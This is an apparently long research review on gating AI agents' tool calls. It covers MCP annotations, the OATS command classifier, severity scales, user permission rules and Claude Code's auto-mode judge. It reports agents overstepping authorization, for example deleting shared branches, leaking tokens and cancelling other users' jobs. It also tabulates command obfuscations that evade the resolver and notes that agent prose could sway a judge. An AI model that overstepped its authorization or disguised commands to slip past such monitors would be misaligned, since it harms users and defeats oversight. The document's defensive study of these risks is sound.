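If the author labels the tool destructive, the host asks the owner to approve all three calls, including a harmless lookup. If the author has lookups in mind and labels the tool read-only, call C runs without approval. No setting of the four hints separates A from C. The same problem affects shell commands and file tools that can either create a new file or overwrite an old one.

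A tool's author can reduce the problem by splitting the tool into one version that can only look up data and another that can change it. An operator can instead write a rule over the parameters, but a rule that catches every dangerous query is much harder to write than one that compares a payment with a limit.

The hints also leave out facts that matter after a call. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice and receives no acknowledgement. Paying again may send the supplier the money twice, assuming success may leave the invoice unpaid, and issuing a refund may return a payment that never happened. The agent can learn from `idempotentHint: false` that paying again is risky, but none of the hints shows it how to find out whether the payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov list eight failures of this general kind and the information needed to prevent each one, and the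 annotations can't fully express any of that information.

Several proposals would extend the vocabulary. In March 2026, the maintainers listed these:

| Proposal | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trust and sensitivity annotations (SEP-1913) | Draft |
| Annotations for governance and user experience (SEP-1984) | Draft |
| `unsafeOutputHint` (SEP-1561) | Proposal |
| `secretHint` (SEP-1560) | Proposal |
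| `trustedHint` (SEP-1487) | Proposal |

SEP-1913, from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, would label a tool's results as well as the tool. According to an unofficial Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a session's sensitivity level could then rise but never fall. The same blog describes a `reversibleHint`, which would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently, and an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out.

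None of these proposals had become part of the protocol as of the latest status lists. An interest group's page in the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, with a changelog entry from April 2026, still lists SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. It also lists a draft on "preflight checks" before a call (SEP-1862) and leaves open whether annotations should be able to change between calls, as `run_sql` would need. The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 focused on other changes. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, described it beforehand as closer to a migration than a release of new features, and the first major change listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) is the removal of sessions. Trofimov and Novikov's paper, published in September, still describes four hints.

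### Declaring more, and showing it to the model

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, by Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), tests a richer form of declaration in a simulated office and a simulated online shop. Each tool has one of four effects:

- *Pure* tools compute a result from their parameters alone.
- *Read* tools look at the system's state without changing it.
- *Write* tools make changes that someone can correct later.
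- *Destructive* tools do something that nobody can take back, such as deleting data, contacting people or moving money.

This approach categorizes a tool by the consequences of using it. Sending an email is destructive because the recipient has read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. This makes it clear how to label `send_email` and `send_money`.

Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent and has a *footprint*, a list of the things it reads and writes, with places for the parameters. A declaration in this style for the payment tool might be:

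```
send_money
  effect:      destructive
  idempotent:  no
  reads:       balance:firm
  writes:      balance:firm, account:{to_account}
```

The footprint includes the account that will receive the money, which the agent fills in as `to_account`, so part of the declaration varies with the call. The declared effect is the same for every call, so `run_sql` would still need a single category.

With these declarations, ordinary code can replay a record of an agent's calls and find violations of three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before making a destructive call, must not repeat a write that isn't idempotent, and must read whatever it is about to change. The check needs no model judge or human labels, but it does need the declarations to be true, which the researchers could ensure because they built the simulated tools themselves.

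Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether a small model behaves better when it can see the declarations. The untrained model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Training on correct examples with the office tools eliminated these, but the habit transferred poorly to the shop, whose tools the model had never seen. The counts for 547 shopping tasks were:

| Model | Destructive calls without confirmation |
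|---|---|
| Untrained | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks, declarations hidden | 24 |
| Trained on office tasks, declarations in the tool descriptions | 19 |

The improvement from 24 to 19 was not statistically significant, and the untrained model still did better than either trained version. But the success rate on purchases, which require confirmation, rose from 32 to 50 percent. The researchers had also renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated training examples, to stop the model from associating confirmation with particular names, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the declarations and the renaming. The experiment covers one training run of one modest-sized model.

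Their explanation is that the model had learned to confirm before using certain tools, rather than before using any tool labelled destructive. Given the same labels, a fixed rule in the host requiring confirmation before every call to a destructive tool would have caught all 19, because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

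## Rules by consequence class: the OATS gateway and a study of users' own rules

An annotation applies to a whole tool, so it can't distinguish a harmless `run_sql` query from one that deletes every invoice. A policy check can look at each call, including its parameters, and assign it to a *consequence class*, a category such as "delete" or "send outside" that groups actions by what they do, regardless of the tool. The operator or the user then needs only one rule per class. This approach depends on classifying each call correctly and choosing rules that stop the right actions.

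### How OATS classifies a command

OATS, the Open Agent Trust System, is a gateway for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and for agents that operate websites. Taneja and Weber (2026) describe and test it in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. Both work for Pheo, the company that sells it. (*Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (2026) is a different specification with the same abbreviation.)

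The gateway runs as a hook, a small program that the host starts before each tool call. It puts the agent's command into one of 33 classes, each with a severity rank. The classes cover running shell commands, writing various kinds of files, changing a code repository, managing passwords and permissions, deploying software, and clicking or typing on a screen.

The part that picks the class, called the resolver, is ordinary code and works in three steps:

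1. Compare the command with a pattern for each class.
2. If several patterns match, choose the class with the highest severity.
3. If no pattern matches, choose `shell_exec`, the general class for shell commands.

The patterns check where words appear as well as which words appear. A web address counts towards "running remote code" only where a download or install command would take its argument. Earlier versions also matched addresses in unrelated text hundreds of characters away. The third step also fixes an earlier fault that let commands through unclassified when they matched nothing.

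The resolver reads only the command. It doesn't receive the agent's explanation, the documentation the agent is following or the record of earlier decisions, so none of these can cause it to put a dangerous command in a milder class. Taneja and Weber classified 200 commands in two installations with different histories, and every command got the same class in both. A small language model writes a plain-English note about each action, but only after the verdict.

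Pheo lists verdicts for commands that an agent produced while installing software, including these:

- `npm install typescript` installs an ordinary package. OATS holds it until a person approves it, but can later let such commands run alone.
- `rm -rf /var/data` deletes a folder and everything in it. OATS classifies this as destructive and always holds it.
- `curl -fsSL URL | bash` downloads a script from a web address and immediately runs it. OATS classifies this as remote execution and blocks it.

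An action's consequence class depends on its parameters as well as the program it runs. In one test, an agent tried an ordinary installation, which OATS held for routine review. The agent then tried to install the same software from a third-party mirror, and OATS blocked that as remote execution.

### Why 13 classes never run unattended

A class can *graduate*, meaning that its actions may eventually run without review, only if its severity rank is below 75. Thirteen classes rank at 75 or above:

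- remote execution, credential access, changes to secrets, and destructive commands
- deployments, changes to access permissions, changes to the configuration of automated builds, and workflow triggers
- webhooks (automatic messages to other systems), repository deletion, merges into a protected branch, changes to branch protection, and irreversible actions on a screen

Taneja and Weber reason that a good record can't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. An agent that has deleted the right folder 500 times can still delete the wrong one, and the data can't be recovered. This argument fits deletion better than it fits changes to webhooks or build settings, which an operator can often reverse. The better reason for including those changes is that they can give the agent or an outsider more power over later actions.

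For the other 20 classes, OATS keeps a separate count for each pair of resource and class, such as documentation files in one repository. Each human approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. When the count reaches a threshold, OATS stops requiring approval for that pair. An agent can therefore gain permission to edit documentation in one repository without gaining any new permissions in another.

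The product's threshold is ten approvals for every class, which Taneja and Weber themselves consider too low. If a fraction ε of an agent's actions are bad, the chance that N independent actions in a row are all good is (1 − ε)^N. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, which gives:

`N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up`

Ten good actions in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 25.9 percent. Taneja and Weber propose these thresholds instead:

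| Kind of action | Failure rate the operator accepts | Approvals in a row | Expected approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading | 10 percent | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary shell commands, screen interaction | 5 percent | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, dependencies, ordinary merges | 2 percent | 149 | 965 |
| The 13 most severe classes | 0 | Never | None suffice |

The last column assumes that the agent's failure rate equals the maximum the operator accepts. Its values are much higher than those in the third column because every rejection restarts the count. Taneja and Weber concede that the operator may never reach the threshold for rarely used classes.

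They also concede that the formula has a deeper problem, because it estimates how often things go wrong while a person reviews each action, and graduation removes that review. The approved actions may also be too similar to count as independent evidence. Even at a failure rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 unattended actions produce five failures on average.

### Testing OATS

Taneja and Weber first applied the resolver to *skills*, folders of written instructions that teach an agent a task. ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, scans skills for malice before publishing them. The registry's three scanners and its model judge all rated 29,257 of 66,192 skill versions clean. In 705 of the clean-rated versions, the resolver found instructions for an action in one of the 13 classes, usually to download and run code. One publisher released 506 of the 705, all with the same installation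 line. Taneja and Weber checked 100 of the 705 by hand, judged 92 detections correct, and found no sign of malice in those 92.

So a skill written in good faith can lead an agent to do something its operator forbids, and a scanner that looks for bad intentions would find nothing to flag. But the count covers written instructions, not what agents did.

Taneja and Weber had Claude Sonnet 5 install skills in disposable containers. While following 39 skills, it ran 144 commands, of which only two matched the documentation word for word. Another 50 belonged to a class that did not appear in the skill's documented code. This is a good reason to check the command rather than the instructions, although all 50 were in the general `shell_exec` class and none was more severe than what the skill had documented.

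In a separate run, the agent worked with 53 skills that the registry had cleared but that documented an action in one of the 13 classes. It attempted such an action with 23 of them, and OATS stopped it every time. The count of 23 leaves out any case where the resolver mistook a dangerous command for an ordinary one. A hand check suggests there were few of these, since 49 of 50 randomly chosen held commands were in the right class.

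The run also shows a drawback of OATS, which interrupted each skill installation 3.2 times on average. Letting ordinary shell commands run unattended would have reduced this to 0.5, but at the proposed threshold, OATS would keep interrupting for those commands for about 143 such installations.

The resolver does much worse when someone rewrites a command to disguise it. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that left the effect unchanged:

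| How they rewrote the command | Cases | Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped it in another shell command | 20 | 100 percent |
| Put it between harmless commands | 15 | 100 percent |
| Ran it through another interpreter, such as Python | 4 | 75 percent |
| Stored part of it in a variable | 5 | 60 percent |
| Encoded it as base64 text | 3 | 33 percent |
| Read a credential file indirectly | 4 | 25 percent |
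| Inserted quotation marks into a word | 5 | 20 percent |
| Downloaded a script first and ran it afterwards | 3 | 0 percent |

The average is 52 percent if each technique has equal weight and 75 percent if each case does. The numbers of cases are small, but the last row reflects a limit of the design. The resolver keeps no record of earlier commands, so it doesn't recognize remote execution when one command downloads a file and a later one runs it. The problem can also arise without an attacker. When one documented installation failed, Claude Sonnet 5 switched by itself to saving the script as a file and reading it.

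The resolver also makes the opposite mistake. It classified a command that wrote a new text file as destructive because the text contained a dangerous-looking command.

OATS takes a median of 67.6 milliseconds per check, which is fast enough to run before every action. But it runs on the same machine as the agent, and Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with shell access could edit the settings that install the hook. Outsiders can rerun the tests, but they can't read the resolver's patterns because its code is proprietary.

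### A severity scale from three properties

OATS has no class specifically for payments, so its list doesn't suit a bookkeeping agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve classes for financial work, from reading data to creating other agents. It treats a draft for a person as fully reversible and a transfer of funds as irreversible.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, instead calculates a severity level from three properties that apply to any kind of work:

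- *Reversibility:* whether the system has an operation that restores the previous state.
- *Scope:* whether the effect reaches another person, an outside address or shared data.
- *Privilege:* whether the action gives somebody lasting access or otherwise expands what they can do.

The scale runs from L0 to L6:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect, or only the task that the user asked for |
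| L1 | A control blocked a harmful attempt |
| L2 | A reversible effect on the user alone |
| L3 | An irreversible effect on the user alone |
| L4 | An effect on another party, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | An expansion of privilege |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that become more severe |

For a harmful action that succeeds, the code checks privilege first, then scope, then reversibility, and stops at the first property that determines the level. An action that expands privilege is therefore L5 even if the user can reverse it.

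Owiredu-Ashley designed the scale to grade attacks in experiments after they happen, not to allow or deny calls. The code is given the attacker's target in advance, such as an email address, and counts an action as harmful only if its parameters match that target. If the owner asked the bookkeeping agent to make the payment and send the email, both actions are L0.

A policy check doesn't know the attacker's target, but it could use the same properties to grade the harm that a call would do if the agent was following planted instructions. The bookkeeping agent's calls would then have these levels:

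| Call | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | L0 | It only reads |
| `add_ledger_entry`, in a ledger only the owner uses | L2 | The owner can remove the line |
| `add_ledger_entry`, in a ledger shared with an accountant | L4 | It changes shared data |
| `send_email` to the owner's own address | L3 | Nobody can unsend it, but it reaches no one else |
| `send_email` to an outside address | L4 | It reaches another party |
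| `send_money` to an outside account | L4 | It reaches another party |

The two emails use the same tool and differ only in the recipient parameter. The two ledger entries could have identical parameters, so the check would have to look up who uses the ledger. Owiredu-Ashley's table for 24 office tools includes both kinds of case. A call that creates a calendar event lists the participants, but a call that cancels one may contain only the event's number, so the code has to look up who was invited.

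*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) also assigns risk tiers to a tool together with its parameters, because the same tool can be used for a narrow request or a bulk change. *POLAR*, the veto system tested on airline and retail tasks, gives credit to an action if another action reverses it, less credit if the remedy leaves some loss, and none if the action has an effect outside the system. If an action is reversible only under a certain condition, POLAR checks a snapshot of the system's state to see whether that condition holds.

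The scale gives payments of one dollar and 100,000 dollars the same level, and it ranks sharing a harmless file above both. An operator who used it for payments would still need a limit on the amount.

Owiredu-Ashley tested the scale on AgentDojo's office tasks. One defence removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The attack success rate then fell from 40 percent to zero by AgentDojo's own measure, which checked only for an email. But in one of 55 runs, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the attacker's message in the title, which is an L4 action on the severity scale. A rule against "sending outside" would cover both routes if whoever wrote it had counted calendar invitations as sending.

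With a different defence, which marks off untrusted text for the model, successful attacks fell from 48 to 40 percent, but runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. Those counts are too small to show that the defence made the remaining attacks worse. The other three models tested, all newer than GPT-4o mini, never carried out a harmful action.

### Classifying tools from their metadata

Owiredu-Ashley could describe 24 tools by hand, but an agent with hundreds of MCP tools, many of them without annotations, needs a faster method. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a gateway in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, classifies each tool when the agent discovers it. The model reads the tool's name, description and input schema, then labels the type of action (such as delete, send or spend), the sensitivity of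 the data, and whether the action affects anyone besides the user. A fixed rule for each label determines whether a call runs, waits for approval or fails.

Three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan refined the model's instructions on 20 of them and tested it on the other 100. The model matched the people's full set of action labels for 69.0 percent of the unseen tools and got the main action right for 90.0 percent. On all 120 tools, a simple keyword search matched the full set for 43.3 percent and the main action for 78.3 percent.

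To test how these errors would affect a user's rules, Yan simulated rules that each forbid one type of action. The gateway let through 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4 percent of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11 percent but raised the second to 7 percent. The model was rarely uncertain, even when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

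Metadata also leaves out the call's parameters and the tool's code, so these labels miss the same information as MCP annotations. The human labels can't correct for this, because the labellers saw the same metadata and didn't run the tools. The 69.0 percent therefore measures agreement with careful readers, not accuracy about what the tools actually do. Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

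### What people do with rules by class

Even with a perfect classifier, someone would still have to choose the rules, and operators can't choose well for every user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems in which users set their own permissions, along with five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability and control. Yan tested whether user-set rules protect people without a professional software background.

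The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Each saw the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's request. Examples were buying a 25-dollar lounge pass and reading the user's private messages. The agent started these seven actions itself, with no attacker involved.

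Yan compared three designs:

- *Approval of every action:* participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- *Automated review:* a language model had compared each action with the user's task beforehand. It allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- *Users' own rules:* before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

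Yan fixed the categories and the reviewing model's verdicts in advance, so errors by the tool classifier could not affect the results.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6 percent | 53.9 percent | 39.6 percent |
| Overreach approved, when the user had to decide | 40.3 percent | 46.1 percent | 66.8 percent |
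| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed most required actions.

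The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. The 35 participants with rules set 140 of them, and 114 were "ask". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133. Those made up most of the 148 overreach actions that the agent carried out, and "allow" rules let the other 15 through automatically.

The gap arose because participants with rules said yes more often when asked. "Ask" rules alone don't explain it, since the participants who were asked to approve every action also decided case by case. If participants with rules had approved overreach at the other group's rate of 40.3 percent, their rules would have blocked about 61 percent of it, slightly more than asking about every action did.

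Part of this may be a selection effect, because cautious participants who chose "never" were no longer asked. But selection can't explain all of it. Even counting those who chose "never" as refusing, 19 of the 35 participants with rules let the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked about every action.

Fatigue is an unlikely cause too, because the participants with rules answered fewer questions than those who approved everything. Their earlier preferences don't fully explain the approvals either. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want the agent to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an action and later had to decide on it under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those the participant approved it. Yan didn't collect reasons, so the cause remains unknown.

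The designs also differed in several ways, including who made the first decision, when, and which actions the participant saw, so the study can't show that writing rules makes people more willing to approve overreach. Of the 35 participants with rules, Yan recruited 19 later and without random assignment. Excluding them made the gaps slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but left only 16 participants with rules. Participants also couldn't lose real money or data in the simulation.

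Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, though they couldn't have known which actions would come up. In the other three categories, no single rule could have been right for every action. For example, the ride and the lounge pass both cost money, so "never" blocks the ride the user requested and "allow" lets the agent buy the pass. Yan suggests narrower rules, based on recipients or amounts, that the system could propose after seeing a user's repeated decisions.

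The high approval rate also raises a concern for OATS, which lets a class of actions graduate after a run of approvals. If people approve two-thirds of the overreach they see, such a run may show only that nobody objected.

The automated reviewer, which had the user's task and a description of each action, treated some actions in the same category differently. It allowed a message to the user's roommate, which the day's tasks required, but referred a public post about the trip to the participant. It treated the ride and the lounge pass alike, referring both. Participants approved almost half of the overreaching actions it referred to them.

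## A model judge that does not read the agent's reasoning: Claude Code's auto mode

In Yan's study, having a language model review each action first spared participants almost half of the questions. Anthropic offers a live version of this arrangement in Claude Code's *auto mode*, where a model judge, rather than the user, decides on the agent's riskier actions. The judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations.

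Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company built auto mode. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93 percent of these requests, often with little attention. Users who wanted fewer questions could set up a sandbox, which needs new settings for each new capability, or turn off all permission checks, which leaves no protection. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate versions of the code on a shared server), and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster.

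### Which actions reach the judge

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Read-only tools run at once, and so does anything that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Anthropic reasons that developers can review them through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.
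3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Suppose that a developer at the bookkeeping firm asks Claude Code to fix a rounding error in the firm's invoicing program:

| Action | Tier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project for `round(` | 1 | Runs, because it only reads |
| Run `npm test`, which the developer has allowed by name | 1 | Runs under the developer's rule |
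| Edit `totals.js` in the project folder | 2 | Runs as an edit inside the project |
| Run `git push --force`, which can overwrite the shared history | 3 | Goes to the classifier |

The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter clears an action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same text again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions clear the filter, so few require this reasoning.

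The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Like the classes in OATS, these rules group actions by their consequences, but they are written in prose and a model interprets them. The prompt also instructs the classifier to judge an action's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess what the script does.

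A blocked agent receives the denial and an instruction to look for a safer method, so a mistaken block usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the judge reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the executable part of each tool call. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's prose, including its descriptions of its commands.

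If the classifier read the agent's prose, the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision, which is the risk Li and colleagues described. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that it had created the files itself.

Tool results could contain a prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, so the planted instruction can't influence its verdict. It can still refuse the action because the user never asked to send passwords anywhere. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an injection.

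Without the results, the classifier can't tell where the agent got a value. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of jobs or made it up. Likewise, it would see the bookkeeping agent's payment to account 4471-0092 but not the invoice, so it couldn't check that the agent had copied the number correctly. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection.

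The company also tried other inputs on its collection of overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| What the classifier received | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, the agent's prose and tool results | Worse than the version Anthropic chose |
| Tool calls alone | Fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |

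This supports treating the user's request and the agent's stated reasons differently. Without the request, the classifier couldn't know that the user wanted a dangerous-looking command. Adding the agent's prose, by contrast, seems to have made the verdicts worse. But Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and it added the prose and the tool results together, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.

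The classifier treats user messages as authority, which causes a problem when one agent delegates work to another. The helper receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so the whole task looks authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, while the task is still recognizable as the first agent's choice. It also reviews the helper's actions at the end, in case something the helper read redirected it.

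### One block for four causes

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- *Overeagerness:* the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but does something the user wouldn't approve, such as using a credential it happened to find.
- *Honest mistakes:* the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
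- *Prompt injection:* planted instructions redirect the agent.
- *Misalignment:* the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

A command that deletes a colleague's branch could have any of these causes. As with the misdirected supplier payment, the loss is the same whatever the cause, and blocking the command prevents it. The classifier therefore has to decide whether the command is dangerous and whether the user authorized it, but not why the agent proposed it.

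The protection isn't equally strong against all four. Anthropic tuned the classifier on examples of overeagerness and honest mistakes from its internal testing. A misaligned model could also choose actions that break no rule, and Anthropic points to chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement for that case.

How often an agent is overeager depends on what the user writes. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks whose prompts differed only in whether they included a statement of consent. The agent went beyond its authorization in 17.1 percent of cases without the statement and in none with it. These figures describe the agent's behaviour rather than the classifier's verdicts, but they show why a judge of overeager actions has to deal with requests that don't state their limits.

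### First results, and the problem of consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Quick filter alone | With the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from employees' real sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6 percent | 17 percent |
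| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8 percent | 5.7 percent |

The reasoning step eliminates most false alarms but also makes the classifier drop some correct ones. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a tool that people leave running for hours, since a filter that blocked one call in twelve would soon reach the limit of 20 blocks.

The 17 percent is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick filter and choose the inputs, so the result may make the classifier look somewhat better than it is. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not released an open benchmark for the classifier, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

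In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a forced push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite history. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

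The difficulty comes from the flexibility that makes a model judge attractive. A fixed rule against forced pushes would have stopped the first example, but it would also stop a developer who had explicitly asked for a forced push. The classifier can tell these cases apart only by deciding what the user's request authorizes, and ordinary requests often leave that unclear.

*Ajar* (2026), which measures several defences for agents, tests auto mode by putting the instruction for each call in the user's message. The classifier allowed every call in this test. This is largely intended, but it means that auto mode offers little protection when the user's own instruction is a mistake.

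### An independent test of ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the limits of the user's authorization are easy to miss. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches, deleting old stored files, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster and restarting services. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many items they cover and how much damage an error could do.

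For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which items the agent could change. A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", for example, authorizes cancelling that user's job for that ticket, while jobs with similar names that belong to other people must survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on the requests in isolated containers and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the request:

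| | All actions | Reviewed by the classifier | File edits inside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 253 | 160 | 93 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 115 of 142 (81.0 percent) | 64 of 91 (70.3 percent) | 51 of 51 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8 percent) | 22 of 69 (31.9 percent) | 0 of 42 |

The last column results from auto mode's design, which allows edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. Version control is a good safeguard for source code, but Ji and colleagues argue that it helps less when the project folder also holds the records of a working system.

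The middle column is more informative about the judge itself. The classifier would need the list of jobs and their owners to identify a job as somebody else's, but the agent got that list from a tool whose results Anthropic removes from the classifier's input. The classifier still responded to general signs of risk. Auto mode missed fewer harmful actions on resources marked as production than on those marked as development (74.7 percent compared with 88.1), but it blocked far more harmless ones (34.8 percent compared with 9.2). It also let through a larger share of harmful actions when the request named a single item than when it covered many, although differences between the tasks explain part of this.

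Overall, the agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 percent with no permission checks. The rate rose only for restarting services, from 43.8 to 59.4 percent. It didn't change for branches and jobs, and it fell slightly for stored files.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0 percent with Anthropic's 17 percent. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, which makes errors much more likely than in ordinary work. They ran each request once, with one model, on the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

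Some of the false positives may also come from different standards for consent. In the benchmark, "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" counts as permission to cancel the job. Anthropic instructs the classifier to be conservative with vague requests and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, so a block that follows those instructions could still be scored as a false positive.

### Auto mode and human reviewers

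A judge that misses some dangerous actions may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports data on this comparison. Users were by then approving 97 percent of permission requests. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, so they did pay attention to some questions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

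Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run, and the vendor recorded the answer. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
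|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6 percent) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89 percent) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is too large to be explained by modest flaws in the study. But the testers worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own code. In Yan's simulation, people with only 18 questions to answer blocked more than half of the overreach. The commands in Anthropic's study were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier that recognizes danger more reliably than missing consent. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked.

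Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

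These percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the comparison includes only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. If the monitoring flags attempts that auto mode has already blocked, those harmless sessions would increase auto mode's total and make its rate look lower. The result points in the same direction as the experiment but is weaker evidence.

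### Tests with simulated attackers

Two outside organizations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks it had held back.

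On those unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier version had caught. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, but this figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes made the classifier block more harmless actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot meant to develop a method for testing such monitors.

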